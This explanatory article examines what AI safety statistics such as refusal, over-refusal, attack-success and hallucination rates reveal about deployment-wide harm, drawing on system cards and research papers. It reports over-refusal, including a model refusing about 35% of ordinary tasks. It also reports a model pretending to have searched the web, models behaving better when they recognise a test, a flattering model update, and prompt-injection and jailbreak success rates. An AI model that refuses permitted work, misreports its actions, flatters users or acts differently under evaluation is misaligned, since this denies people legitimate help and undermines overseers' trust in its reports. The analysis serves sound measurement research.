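# What per-interaction safety statistics do and do not say about the effects of deployed AI

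## What do per-interaction safety statistics measure?

A per-interaction safety statistic is a rate calculated over individual queries, responses or conversations with an AI system. The companies that build large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, publish these rates when they release a model, usually in a technical document called a system card. The most common are the percentages of harmful requests the model declines, harmless requests it declines by mistake, attacks on its safeguards that succeed, and answers that contain something false. People disagree about how much one can infer from these rates about a school system, a court or a profession in which many people have begun to use the model.

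Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is a typical source of per-interaction safety statistics. The two names refer to one model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests in seven languages. When the requests came through the programming interface, with no further instructions, 94.67% of the responses were harmless. On claude.ai, the consumer site, where a system prompt (a standing set of instructions) applies to every chat, the figure was 99.53%. The model refused no harmless requests in the first setting and 0.34% of them in the second.

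If most law firms in a country drafted their contracts with this one model, a single flaw in it would enter all their contracts at once. The card covers seven areas of evaluation, from cybersecurity to the model's own welfare, but none of them is this kind of shared dependence, and no section heading mentions it. The card does include one assessment of an effect on an institution, which is Anthropic's estimate of how much the model speeds up the company's own AI research.

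### How the rates are made

Each rate is a fraction, and whoever computes it must first decide which prompts to use, how to sample the model's answers, who or what grades them, and which cases count in the numerator and the denominator.

The *refusal rate* is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Calculating it requires first sorting prompts into harmful and harmless ones, a step that is easily left out. An entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, which the OECD hosts without vetting, gives the formula as rejected queries divided by all queries. By that formula, a model that receives 100 harmful and 100 harmless queries scores 50% whether it rejects all the harmful queries and none of the harmless ones, or half of each.

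Anthropic reports a slightly broader measure, the harmless response rate, which counts every response that did not help with the requested harm, whether the model declined outright or steered the user elsewhere. The prompts span 16 areas of its usage policy. The rate depends heavily on how strict the grader is. The 94.67% was 1.7 points below the figure for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's previous release, and Anthropic traced most of that gap to questions about illegal drugs. In one case the model declined to name an injection dose and then described how to make injecting safer. Many such answers discouraged drug use but failed the test because they included procedural detail. Anthropic calls its grading deliberately conservative, and a doctor who works in harm reduction might well have passed some of them. The drop was still useful because it led Anthropic's reviewers to the model's habit of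 giving procedural detail in answers about illegal drugs.

The *over-refusal rate* is the share of harmless requests that a model wrongly declines. Anthropic measures it with harmless prompts that touch on sensitive subjects in the same 16 areas. For Claude Fable 5, an earlier model from June, it reports an over-refusal rate of 0.01% through the programming interface and 0.59% on claude.ai. Outside testers saw far more refusals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, and nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions from the testing firm Vals AI.

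Both sets of numbers can be right, because Anthropic ran its evaluation without the extra safeguards used in production. Anthropic had tuned those safeguards to be cautious. They send questions on some topics to an older model, and on Agents' Last Exam they misclassified ordinary science questions as biology or cybersecurity. The prompts also differed. More importantly, the 0.01% figure covers only the model, and customers use the model with its safeguards.

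The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts to obtain forbidden output that succeed under a stated test procedure. These attempts include jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get the model past its restrictions, and prompt injections, in which a third party plants instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page. Most of the confusion about the rate comes from its denominator, the set of attempts counted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two results for prompt injections. In OpenAI's own test, the model withstood 99.79% of attacks, averaged over queries, for a success rate of 0.21%. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, with 1,810 selected attacks, the success rate was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

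The 8.5% figure estimates the chance that at least one of 15 attempts on a scenario succeeds. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to work, each would succeed about 0.6% of the time. The two tests used different attacks, so their per-attempt rates need not match exactly, but on that rough assumption most of the forty-fold gap between 0.21% and 8.5% comes from the number of attempts. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, lists what jailbreak success depends on: the threat model (what the attacker knows and can do), the number of attempts, the evaluator and the defences in place. An attack success rate is nearly impossible to interpret without those details.

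The choice of attacks can also make the newest model look better by comparison. OpenAI keeps a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that automated attackers wrote to defeat its past models, so it expected those models to do badly on them. Some of the gain from one generation to the next therefore comes from how the prompts were chosen. To limit how much training on similar attacks could inflate the scores, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that had supplied no training data.

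The *hallucination rate* is the share of answers, or of claims within answers, that are false or made up. The two versions can give very different results. An answer with one wrong date among forty claims counts as wrong under the first and as 2.5% wrong under the second. OpenAI scores whole answers. It takes conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error, has the new model respond, and checks whether the response contains any error and whether it repeats the flagged one.

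Whether one model hallucinates more than another depends partly on whether errors are measured as a share of all questions asked or only of those answered. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 12 wrong, its error rate is 12% of the questions asked and 20% of the questions answered. This choice can affect comparisons between Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5, because Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often on factual questions that it had to answer from memory, and so gave more correct and more incorrect answers.

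OpenAI deliberately picks hard cases for both its safety and factual tests. As a result, it says, "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic." The figures are useful for comparing two models on cases where earlier models went wrong, but they do not estimate how often failures happen in ordinary use. Anyone estimating the total number of failures would need that rate to multiply by the volume of use.

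### From one response to a whole population

A safety rate can be calculated per response, conversation, user, organisation or population, and the same behaviour gives a different number at each level. In Anthropic's child-safety tests through the API, the model responded harmlessly to 99.90% of single harmful requests. In longer conversations, where a simulated user pressed step by step towards a harmful end, it behaved appropriately throughout in 84% of cases, with a margin of 6 points either way. A conversation fails if any response in it fails. These conversations were also designed to be harder, so the drop cannot be attributed to the change of unit alone. On claude.ai, with the system prompt in place, the rate for conversations was 100%.

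OpenAI simulates long conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, and reports the share of the assistant's messages that comply with its policies. This rate covers emotional reliance as a topic, but it counts messages, so it would not change if a person came to rely on a chatbot over six months of compliant messages.

Figures for users and organisations are scarcer. Anthropic's June release announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: The System Card*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, gives figures for a safeguard that affects some machine-learning work, which triggers in 0.03% of queries and 0.1% of organisations. The commentator thinks neither figure captures the real harm, arguing that if a tenth of organisations worry that the model is quietly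 giving them worse work, the loss of trust does more damage than an open drop in quality would in 0.3% of cases. There is no count of how many organisations do worry, but customers who never triggered the safeguard may still distrust the model, and trigger rates can't measure that distrust.

Distrust of that kind would be a small example of a *system-level outcome*, a change in the state of a group, institution or society that follows from deployment as a whole. The law firms' dependence on one model would be a larger example. Such outcomes can be good or bad, and some are the sum of many individual errors.

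*Structural risk*, a narrower idea, is risk from the way a technology changes incentives, dependencies and institutions, even without any single misuse or malfunction. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe described it in a 2019 essay, *Thinking About Risks From AI*. People had mostly divided the dangers of AI into accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend, and misuse, where someone uses it to do harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories focus on the last step before the harm and leave out how the technology had already changed the situation in which everyone was acting. They added structure as a third perspective. For instance, if lawyers on one side of a dispute can file ten times as many motions with AI help, the other side has reason to do the same, and the court's backlog grows even if every motion is accurate and lawful.

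Under this scheme, refusal rates and attack success rates concern misuse, and hallucination rates concern accidents. Nothing in the court example would show up in any of them. Nobody designed refusal rates to capture such effects, but it is fair to ask how well they measure what they were designed to measure.

### How sound the rates are on their own terms

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, May 2026) is an audit of 21 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, though its results table lists 22. It used four benchmarks and collected more than 7.1 million prompt-response pairs. Two other language models classified each response as refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. The safe compliance class matters because a model can engage with a hateful prompt and correct its premise, which a refusal rate alone would count as a failure.

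From the three classes Al Hasan and Biswas compute two conditional probabilities. The over-refusal rate is P(refusal | harmless prompt), and the harmful compliance rate is P(unsafe compliance | harmful prompt). These are the results for four of the models on OR-Bench, a benchmark that consists largely of harmless prompts which look dangerous:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts met with unsafe compliance |
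|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Airavata, an Indian model, refuses two in five harmless prompts and gives unsafe help on more than one in ten harmful ones. Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates is −0.032. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that over-refusal carries essentially no information about harmful compliance, which is a bit strong for so few models. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of about −0.46 to 0.41, which is consistent with a moderate relationship in either direction. The table supports the weaker claims that a model that refuses a lot may not be safe and that one number cannot represent both rates.

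The audit also found that refusals are much easier to grade than harm. The two judges' over-refusal rates had a correlation of 0.990, compared with only 0.356 for their harmful compliance rates. Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance rate was 0.11% according to one judge and 1.12% according to the other. The judges disagreed mostly about answers that included partial disclaimers or gave help indirectly. One of the researchers then inspected 50 cases of disagreement by hand and reported agreeing with the first judge in 47 and with the second in 41. Those numbers cannot both be right if the judges really differed in all 50 cases, unless "agreement" had a looser meaning in the hand check, so the check does little to show which judge to trust.

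In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) focused on the grader. They chose five safety benchmarks that all draw their categories of harm from major AI companies' usage policies, so one might expect the benchmarks to agree. Each benchmark has a set of prompts and a scorer, meaning the judge model with its instructions, scale and threshold. They paired every prompt set with every scorer and tested 13 open models on all 25 combinations. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers graded that same answer, so any difference between scorers on a given prompt set is a difference in grading.

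On the prompts of one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, the benchmark's own scorer marked 97% of responses unsafe, while the other four scorers marked about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% of the same responses unsafe. ForbiddenQuestions is an extreme case because its scorer treats almost any answer as a violation, whereas the strictest of the others, from JailbreakBench, requires specific harmful details. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left the ForbiddenQuestions scorer out of comparisons that need to tell models apart. The median standard deviation in a model's unsafe rate was 0.155 when the scorer changed and 0.099 when the prompts changed. The scorer mattered more for 8 of the 13 models. They call this result "suggestive rather than conclusive", which seems right for so small a sample. The design also cannot separate the effect of the judge model from that of the wording of its instructions.

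Models' rankings were more stable than their scores, at least at the top and bottom. Gemma-2-9B stayed among the three safest models in every combination that went into the ranking, and two models whose refusal behaviour had been deliberately removed stayed among the four least safe. The order was less stable in the middle, where one model adapted for finance ranged over nine places depending on the benchmark. A buyer can probably use any of these tests to avoid the least safe models, but a difference between two middling models may reflect the choice of scorer.

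Some kinds of harm are also harder to measure consistently than others. If several benchmarks measure the same thing under the label "privacy", then the privacy rankings of models from two benchmarks should be more alike than the rankings for privacy and other categories within one benchmark. Khan and Hadfield-Menell applied this test to ten categories, and four passed, all narrowly. Fraud did best, with a correlation of 0.84 across benchmarks and 0.81 within them. For privacy the figures were 0.29 and 0.69, and political campaigning and hate speech did about as badly. A model's privacy score therefore depends more on the benchmark than on how the model handles privacy. They consider the analysis exploratory, partly because two benchmarks can put the same label on different kinds of prompts.

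The models in both studies are open ones, many of them small, and the leading companies may well have better graders, but they still face the same problem. Anthropic notes that scores for its older models shift from one card to the next because it updates its evaluations, and OpenAI warns that scores from its past cards are generally not comparable with new ones. Statistical care has also been rare across the field. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks in which 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Anthropic does report margins of error, such as ±0.73 points on its 94.67%, but these cannot account for the effect of changing the grader. The 1.7-point drop from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1, measured under one protocol, is decent evidence that something changed, but the same gap between a Claude model and a GPT model, each graded by its own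 maker, would be very weak evidence of a difference between them.

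## How far can a measured rate be scaled up to a whole deployment?

The simplest way to get from a test to a deployment is to multiply. If a model gives a dangerous dose in 0.01% of its answers about medicines, and people ask it a million such questions a day, one should expect about 100 dangerous answers a day. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, writes the general form as

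expected failures = Q × p

where Q is the number of queries and p is the chance that any one of them ends in failure.

For many harms, the expected total, Q × p, is most of what a planner needs. Suppose a model invents one in every 500 legal citations it gives, and each invented citation takes a lawyer an hour to catch. One lawyer's lost hour does not make another's any worse, so the hours add up, and a model with half the error rate wastes half as many. Broadwater offers the formula as a first-order approximation for independent queries, but it also gives the expected total when failures cluster, as long as p is the true average over the queries people send. Independence matters for other questions, such as how bad the worst day will be.

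### Getting the rate right

The best evidence that a developer can measure p before release comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took de-identified ChatGPT conversations with an older model and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model wrote the next reply, and a grader model checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving the user about a tool. After release, they ran the same grader on real traffic. The work covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and release, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates.

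That is a good result, though the correlation makes it look a little better than it is. Some misbehaviours are much more common than others, and a forecaster who knew only the previous model's rates would know that too. For GPT-5.4, the one release where the researchers fixed their predictions before seeing the outcomes, assuming that the rates had not changed worked about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was more useful where rates had changed, giving the better estimate for eight of the 11 misbehaviours whose rate moved by a factor of at least 1.5.

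Williams and colleagues' largest prediction error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. At a billion replies a day, that would be 352,000 cases a day instead of 17,000. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, and estimate that with a perfect copy of the real environment, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

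Tests made of hard prompts are a poorer guide to ordinary use. Williams and colleagues also tried to forecast from OpenAI's standard set of prompts that had tripped up earlier models. When the rate of a type of forbidden content changed noticeably, forecasts from those prompts got the direction right 54% of the time, close to chance, compared with 92% for the simulation. Models can also usually tell such tests from real use. GPT-5.2 identified at least 98.9% of transcripts from a range of conventional evaluations as tests, but mistook only 5.38% of real conversations for tests. A model that recognizes a test may behave better in it, which makes a good score harder to trust.

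Q has to match the test as well. Broadwater ran 90 prompts from a benchmark of unsafe requests 100 times each, and the small model Gemma 3N gave a harmful response 5.4% of the time. Multiplying 5.4% by everything people ask Gemma would be absurd, since most of them want help with an email. It is safer to split p in two:

expected failures = Q × s × f

Here s is the share of traffic of the relevant kind, and f is the failure rate on that traffic. A benchmark can at best estimate f. The share s has to come from real traffic, which usually only the company can see, though outsiders can roughly estimate s from public data. When Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which seems tolerable for such old data.

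The count also depends on what qualifies as a failure. When Broadwater counted only harmful responses, Gemma had 5,361 failures per 100,000 queries and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B had 1,262. Including responses that merely failed to refuse raised the figures to 19,504 and 1,715. Including gibberish as well left Gemma's total unchanged and raised GPT-OSS's to 7,821. The outputs were the same in all three counts, but Gemma's failure rate was about 4, 11 or 2.5 times GPT-OSS's, depending on the definition.

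Even a well-measured rate becomes out of date. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often, and for a wider range of tasks, the longer they have it. Williams and colleagues found that a typical misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week within one release than between consecutive releases, although OpenAI was also adjusting its system prompts during those weeks. They therefore suggest forecasting from the most recent traffic.

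### What a clean test leaves open

The failures that people fear most may never appear in testing. If a model fails each test with probability p, its chance of passing n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n tests with no failures, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

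After 3,000 tests with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. At a billion queries a day, that rate would produce a million failures a day, though the true number could be zero. Lowering the bound to one expected failure a day would take three billion tests with no failures.

Large simulations have the same limit. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations has roughly a 10% chance of containing it, while a service with a billion conversations a day would produce it about 100 times daily. One remedy they propose is to oversample the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correct for the oversampling, but this works only if researchers already have a fair idea of which conversations those are.

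The rule of three also assumes that the tests are independent. If the 3,000 tests were 100 prompts run 30 times each, and the prompt almost always determines the outcome, the effective sample size is closer to 100, and the bound is about 3%.

### What one average can hide

If each try has an independent 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 tries has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. But the same 0.1% rate could arise because one prompt in 1,000 always works and the other 999 never do. In that case, an attacker who picks one prompt at random and sends it 1,000 times has only a 0.1% chance of success. An attacker who picks a prompt at random for each try has about a 63% chance again. An attacker who has read on a forum which prompt works will succeed on the first try.

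*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses repeated runs to estimate the probability of a behaviour separately for each prompt. It then reports the average probability, the worst case, and the number of prompts whose probability exceeds a threshold. Suppose two models are tested on the same 100 harmful prompts. One refuses each prompt 99% of the time, so its average and worst-case refusal rates are both 99%. The other always refuses 99 of the prompts and never refuses the last, so its average is also 99% but its worst case is zero. A casual user would hardly notice the difference, but someone looking for a weak spot would care most about the worst case.

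Failures can also cluster in a small group of people. If a million users each send 1,000 messages a year and the failure rate is 0.1%, there will be a million failures. If these fall at random, about 632,000 people see at least one and hardly anyone sees more than five. But they could also all fall on 2,000 people, with 500 each. This clustering matters little if the failures are wrong dates in history answers, but 500 replies that encourage a delusion could ruin someone's life, where one or two would probably have no effect.

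Fortune (2025) describes a real case of this kind. Allan Brooks, a ChatGPT user with no history of mental illness, spiralled into paranoia for about three weeks before another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped him break free. However many bad replies he received in those weeks, they would not noticeably change a rate calculated over all of ChatGPT's traffic.

Failures can also cluster in time. A service with a million queries a day and a failure rate of 0.1% averages 1,000 failures a day. If the failures are independent, nearly every day has between 900 and 1,100, and the people who deal with them can hire enough staff for that number. If instead a shared flaw makes every answer fail on one day in 1,000, the average is the same, but 999 days have no failures and one has a million. Staff who could handle 1,000 failures every day might not be able to handle a million in one day.

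Expected harm is the expected number of failures multiplied by the average harm per failure, and that average may be very hard to estimate. Suppose that of a million failures, 999,999 cost someone a dollar each and one costs 100 million dollars. The average is about 101 dollars, nearly all of it from a single case. An investigator who examined 10,000 randomly chosen failures would have a 99% chance of missing that case and reporting an average of one dollar. This is a minor problem for harms like wasted time, but for help with a biological weapon, we can learn very little about the damage from the number of failures.

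Scaling up a rate also assumes that people keep behaving as they did when it was measured. But attackers share methods that work, and users may check a model's answers less as it becomes more accurate. Some harms also don't come from individual bad answers. Developers can misjudge such changes even when they have plenty of data. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter people. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the company admitted that it had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions and too little to how their interactions with the chatbot change over time. The simulations by Williams and colleagues have a related gap, because they replace only one reply and can't show how the user would have reacted to it. Early attempts to simulate several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts, so the gap may not matter much for the misbehaviours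 they track, though it would matter more for something like growing attachment to a chatbot.

### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

A test with no failures contains more information than the rule of three uses. A model may have refused two requests even though it was 1,000 times more likely to comply with one than the other. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, use such near misses to predict failures in a much larger deployment.

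The method first assigns each test query an *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. One way to estimate it is to sample many responses and count how many show the behaviour. Another way, which takes less computation, is to choose a specific harmful answer and calculate the probability that the model would produce it. This is possible because language models assign a probability to every piece of text they generate, and the result can be useful even when it is tiny.

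In a large deployment, much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Scaling up therefore means using the highest probabilities among, for example, 1,000 queries to estimate the highest among 100,000. Hydrologists face a similar problem when they use 50 years of river levels to estimate the height of a once-in-500-years flood. Extreme-value theory is the branch of statistics for such problems. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution comes to resemble one of only three shapes, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel shape.

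To use it they convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. If the tail is Gumbel, then among the highest scores there is nearly a straight-line relation:

log(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst query in a deployment of n queries, they set the share to 1/n, solve for ψ, and convert the answer back into a probability.

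The line's implications can be worked out in a simplified example with two points instead of ten. Suppose the top 1 in 100 test queries has an elicitation probability of 0.01%, and the top 1 in 1,000 has 0.1%. The negative natural logarithms of those probabilities are 9.21 and 6.91, so a tenfold increase in queries multiplied the logarithm by 0.75. Under the Gumbel assumption, each further tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.75 again. At 10,000 queries the logarithm is 5.18, which means the worst query succeeds 0.56% of the time. At 100,000 it is 3.89, and the worst query succeeds about 2.1% of the time, or about once in 50 tries. The extrapolation gives this rate even though no test query succeeded more than a fraction of a percent of the time.

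The same fitted tail yields two other forecasts. One is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. The other is the chance of at least one failure when people send n queries once each, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). With enough queries, that chance can be high even if each one is unlikely to cause a failure.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. Using 100 to 1,000 of the queries, they forecast the risk of the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. When they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, against 72% for a simpler method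 that fits a bell curve to all the scores. But the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more than that.

In most of these experiments, the "failure" was a specific harmful sentence or keyword, chosen because its probability is easy to compute. In a smaller experiment, full responses were sampled from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for a telling keyword anywhere in the text. The forecasts also held up in this experiment, correctly predicting in 75% of cases whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist shutdown, though a model's choice between two listed options may be weak evidence of what it would do as an agent.

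For a developer deciding whether to add a safeguard, a forecast that is usually within a factor of ten is a real improvement on the rule of three, which can't distinguish between zero failures and a million. A factor of ten is still a large error by most engineering standards.

The method makes the demanding assumptions that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that attackers do not adapt. Jones and colleagues studied neither a shift in the distribution nor attackers who adapt. Because the line is fitted to ten points, it depends heavily on which ten queries happened to be in the test, and a type of attack too rare to appear in the test will not affect it. The deployments they simulated were at most about 1,000 times larger than the tests. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries with only "slightly more extrapolation", but going from 1,000 queries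 to a billion is a factor of a million, and there is no evidence yet that the line stays straight that far.

### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

The fullest public attempt to put numbers on a rare and serious problem across a whole deployment is OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. For messages the estimate was 0.05%, under a wider definition that takes in implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI also tested an updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. Its responses complied with the company's guidelines 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous GPT-5. It gave similar figures for two other problems:

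| | Weekly users with signs | Messages with signs | Failures on hard test, before and after | Estimated fall in failures in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 23% → 9% | 65% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 73% → 8% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% → 3% | about 80% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, and Platformer converted the percentages into numbers of people: 1.2 million a week with signs of suicidal intent, 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million with signs of unhealthy attachment. These groups overlap. Multiplying by the number of users is right here, because small percentages are most misleading when there are this many users.

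We can't calculate how many of these people got a bad response, because OpenAI published the share of messages (s in the formula above) but not the failure rate in real use (f), for which it gave only the relative fall. At a billion messages a day, 0.05% would be 500,000 messages with signs of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's figures are consistent with ChatGPT responding badly to 9% of them, which would be 45,000 bad responses a day, or to 0.5%, which would be 2,500.

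OpenAI picked the hard test's conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, so the 9% failure rate can't be applied to ChatGPT's conversations in general. The test also graded responses on several conditions, of which directing people to helplines is only one. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* nevertheless reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to crisis helplines 9% of the time. The hard tests are more useful as evidence of progress, since failures fell both on the tests and in real use in all three categories, although the tests showed a larger improvement in two of them. On self-harm, failures fell by 61% on the test and by an estimated 65% in real use. On psychosis and emotional reliance, they fell by 89% and 94% on the tests, compared with 65% and about 80% in real use.

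The shares are rough estimates. These conversations are so rare that even an accurate detector can be wrong about many of the people it flags. Suppose 0.1% of users are planning suicide, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 0.19% of users, and more than half of those flags will be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and says its estimates may change materially. Even clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a response was acceptable.

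A detector can also miss people. In October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported that its testers had discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and that no parent alert arrived. According to *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to activate after accounts are linked and that most of the tests had probably ended by then. The testers answered that some of the accounts had been linked long enough for alerts to activate. Parent alerts may well use a different detector from the one behind the October 2025 estimates, so this is only weak evidence that those estimates are too low.

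OpenAI's account of long conversations gives a better reason to doubt that failures are spread evenly. *Helping people when they need it most* (OpenAI, August 2025) says that the company's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". ChatGPT might point someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention their intent, but many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. If so, bad responses fall disproportionately on the people who talk to it longest, and some of those people are likely to be the most isolated. In October, OpenAI reported over 95% reliability on a new set of difficult long conversations, which suggests that the problem had shrunk.

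Newer figures mostly measure improvement. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports that safe responses improved by 50% on difficult tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% where the warning signs were spread across separate chats. The company gave no starting points, and a 50% improvement could mean going from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. It also did not update the estimate of 0.15% of weekly users. Its first report on teenagers (October 2026) does include new figures on exposure. According to 凤凰网's account of the report, teenagers use ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch. If safeguards weaken in long conversations, that 2% deserves more attention than the average.

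A weekly share can't be turned into a yearly one either. If 1.2 million people show signs of suicidal intent each week, the total for a year must be somewhere between 1.2 million, if they are the same people every week, and over 60 million, if they are different people each week. The number of people who need help depends on how much the weekly groups overlap.

The largest gap in OpenAI's figures is what happened to these people afterwards. Many of the 1.2 million would have been thinking about suicide without ChatGPT, since any group of 800 million people includes many in despair. Some may have called a helpline because ChatGPT suggested it, and others may have put off talking to a friend because they had already talked to a chatbot. Whether a response met the guidelines doesn't show whether it helped or harmed the person. Finding out whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the number of suicides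 would require comparing what happened to similar people who did and did not use it, and OpenAI's figures include neither deaths nor a comparison group.

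## Why can harm rise when the error rate falls?

Multiplying an error rate by a volume of use treats people's behaviour as fixed, but people adjust to how accurate a tool is. A lawyer checking citations from a chatbot with a 5% error rate finds one bad citation per 20 checks, on average. At a 2% error rate, finding one takes 50 checks, or more than four hours of work at five minutes a check. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes the same problem in workplaces generally, where checking can use up the time the tool saved and people tend to assume that a polished answer is correct. Some people will therefore check less, and many will use the improved tool for more of their work.

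The number of errors that get through is

undetected errors = uses × error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

Here is how the formula works with invented figures:

| | Uses | Error rate | Share caught | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tool | 100 million | 5% | 80% | 1 million |
| Better tool, more use | 300 million | 2% | 40% | 3.6 million |
| Better tool, same use | 100 million | 2% | 40% | 1.2 million |

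The better tool makes 60% fewer errors per use, but people now miss 60% of the errors instead of 20%. Undetected errors would therefore rise by a fifth even if use stayed the same. Because use also tripled, 3.6 times as many errors go undetected.

Harm falls when the error rate falls by a larger factor than the combined growth in uses and in the share of errors missed. In the example, the error rate fell by a factor of 2.5, while uses and the share missed each tripled, for a ninefold increase. If people had kept catching 80% of errors, use could have grown to 250 million before undetected errors passed the old total. At a constant 100 million uses, the share caught could have dropped to 50% without exceeding that total. With the old tool, 1% of uses ended in an undetected error, so a new tool with an error rate below 1% leaves fewer undetected errors per use even if nobody checks anything.

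People can catch a smaller share of errors without becoming less careful. Suppose that 80 of the old tool's every 100 errors were obvious and 20 were subtle, and that people caught only the obvious ones. If a new tool makes only the 20 subtle errors, the error rate falls to a fifth of what it was and the catch rate falls from 80% to zero. The same 20 errors still get through, so the improvement only saves people some checking.

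More undetected errors need not mean more harm, because people might otherwise have done the same tasks less accurately. If they would have handled the extra 200 million tasks by guesswork that was wrong 10% of the time, they would have made 20 million errors, far more than 3.6 million.

### Less attention

Checking less can be rational. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a recruiter who can either accept an AI's advice about a candidate or make an effort to find the right answer. Suppose the recruiter would give up 20% of the value of a right decision to avoid that effort. If the AI is right 75% of the time, the recruiter does better by making the effort, and every decision is right because the model assumes that effort always succeeds. If the AI is right 85% of the time, the recruiter does better by accepting its advice, and 15% of decisions are wrong. The better AI therefore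 benefits the recruiter but harms the employer, who wanted the right people. In Dell'Acqua's full model, the AI's confidence varies from candidate to candidate, but the same logic applies.

Dell'Acqua tested this on 181 professional recruiters from a freelance platform. Each judged 44 job applications on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an OECD survey that had tested people's maths skills, so every decision had a right answer. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or one that was about 75% accurate, about 85% accurate or nearly perfect, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. The analysis covers the last 32 applications, because the first 12 were practice, and excludes 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

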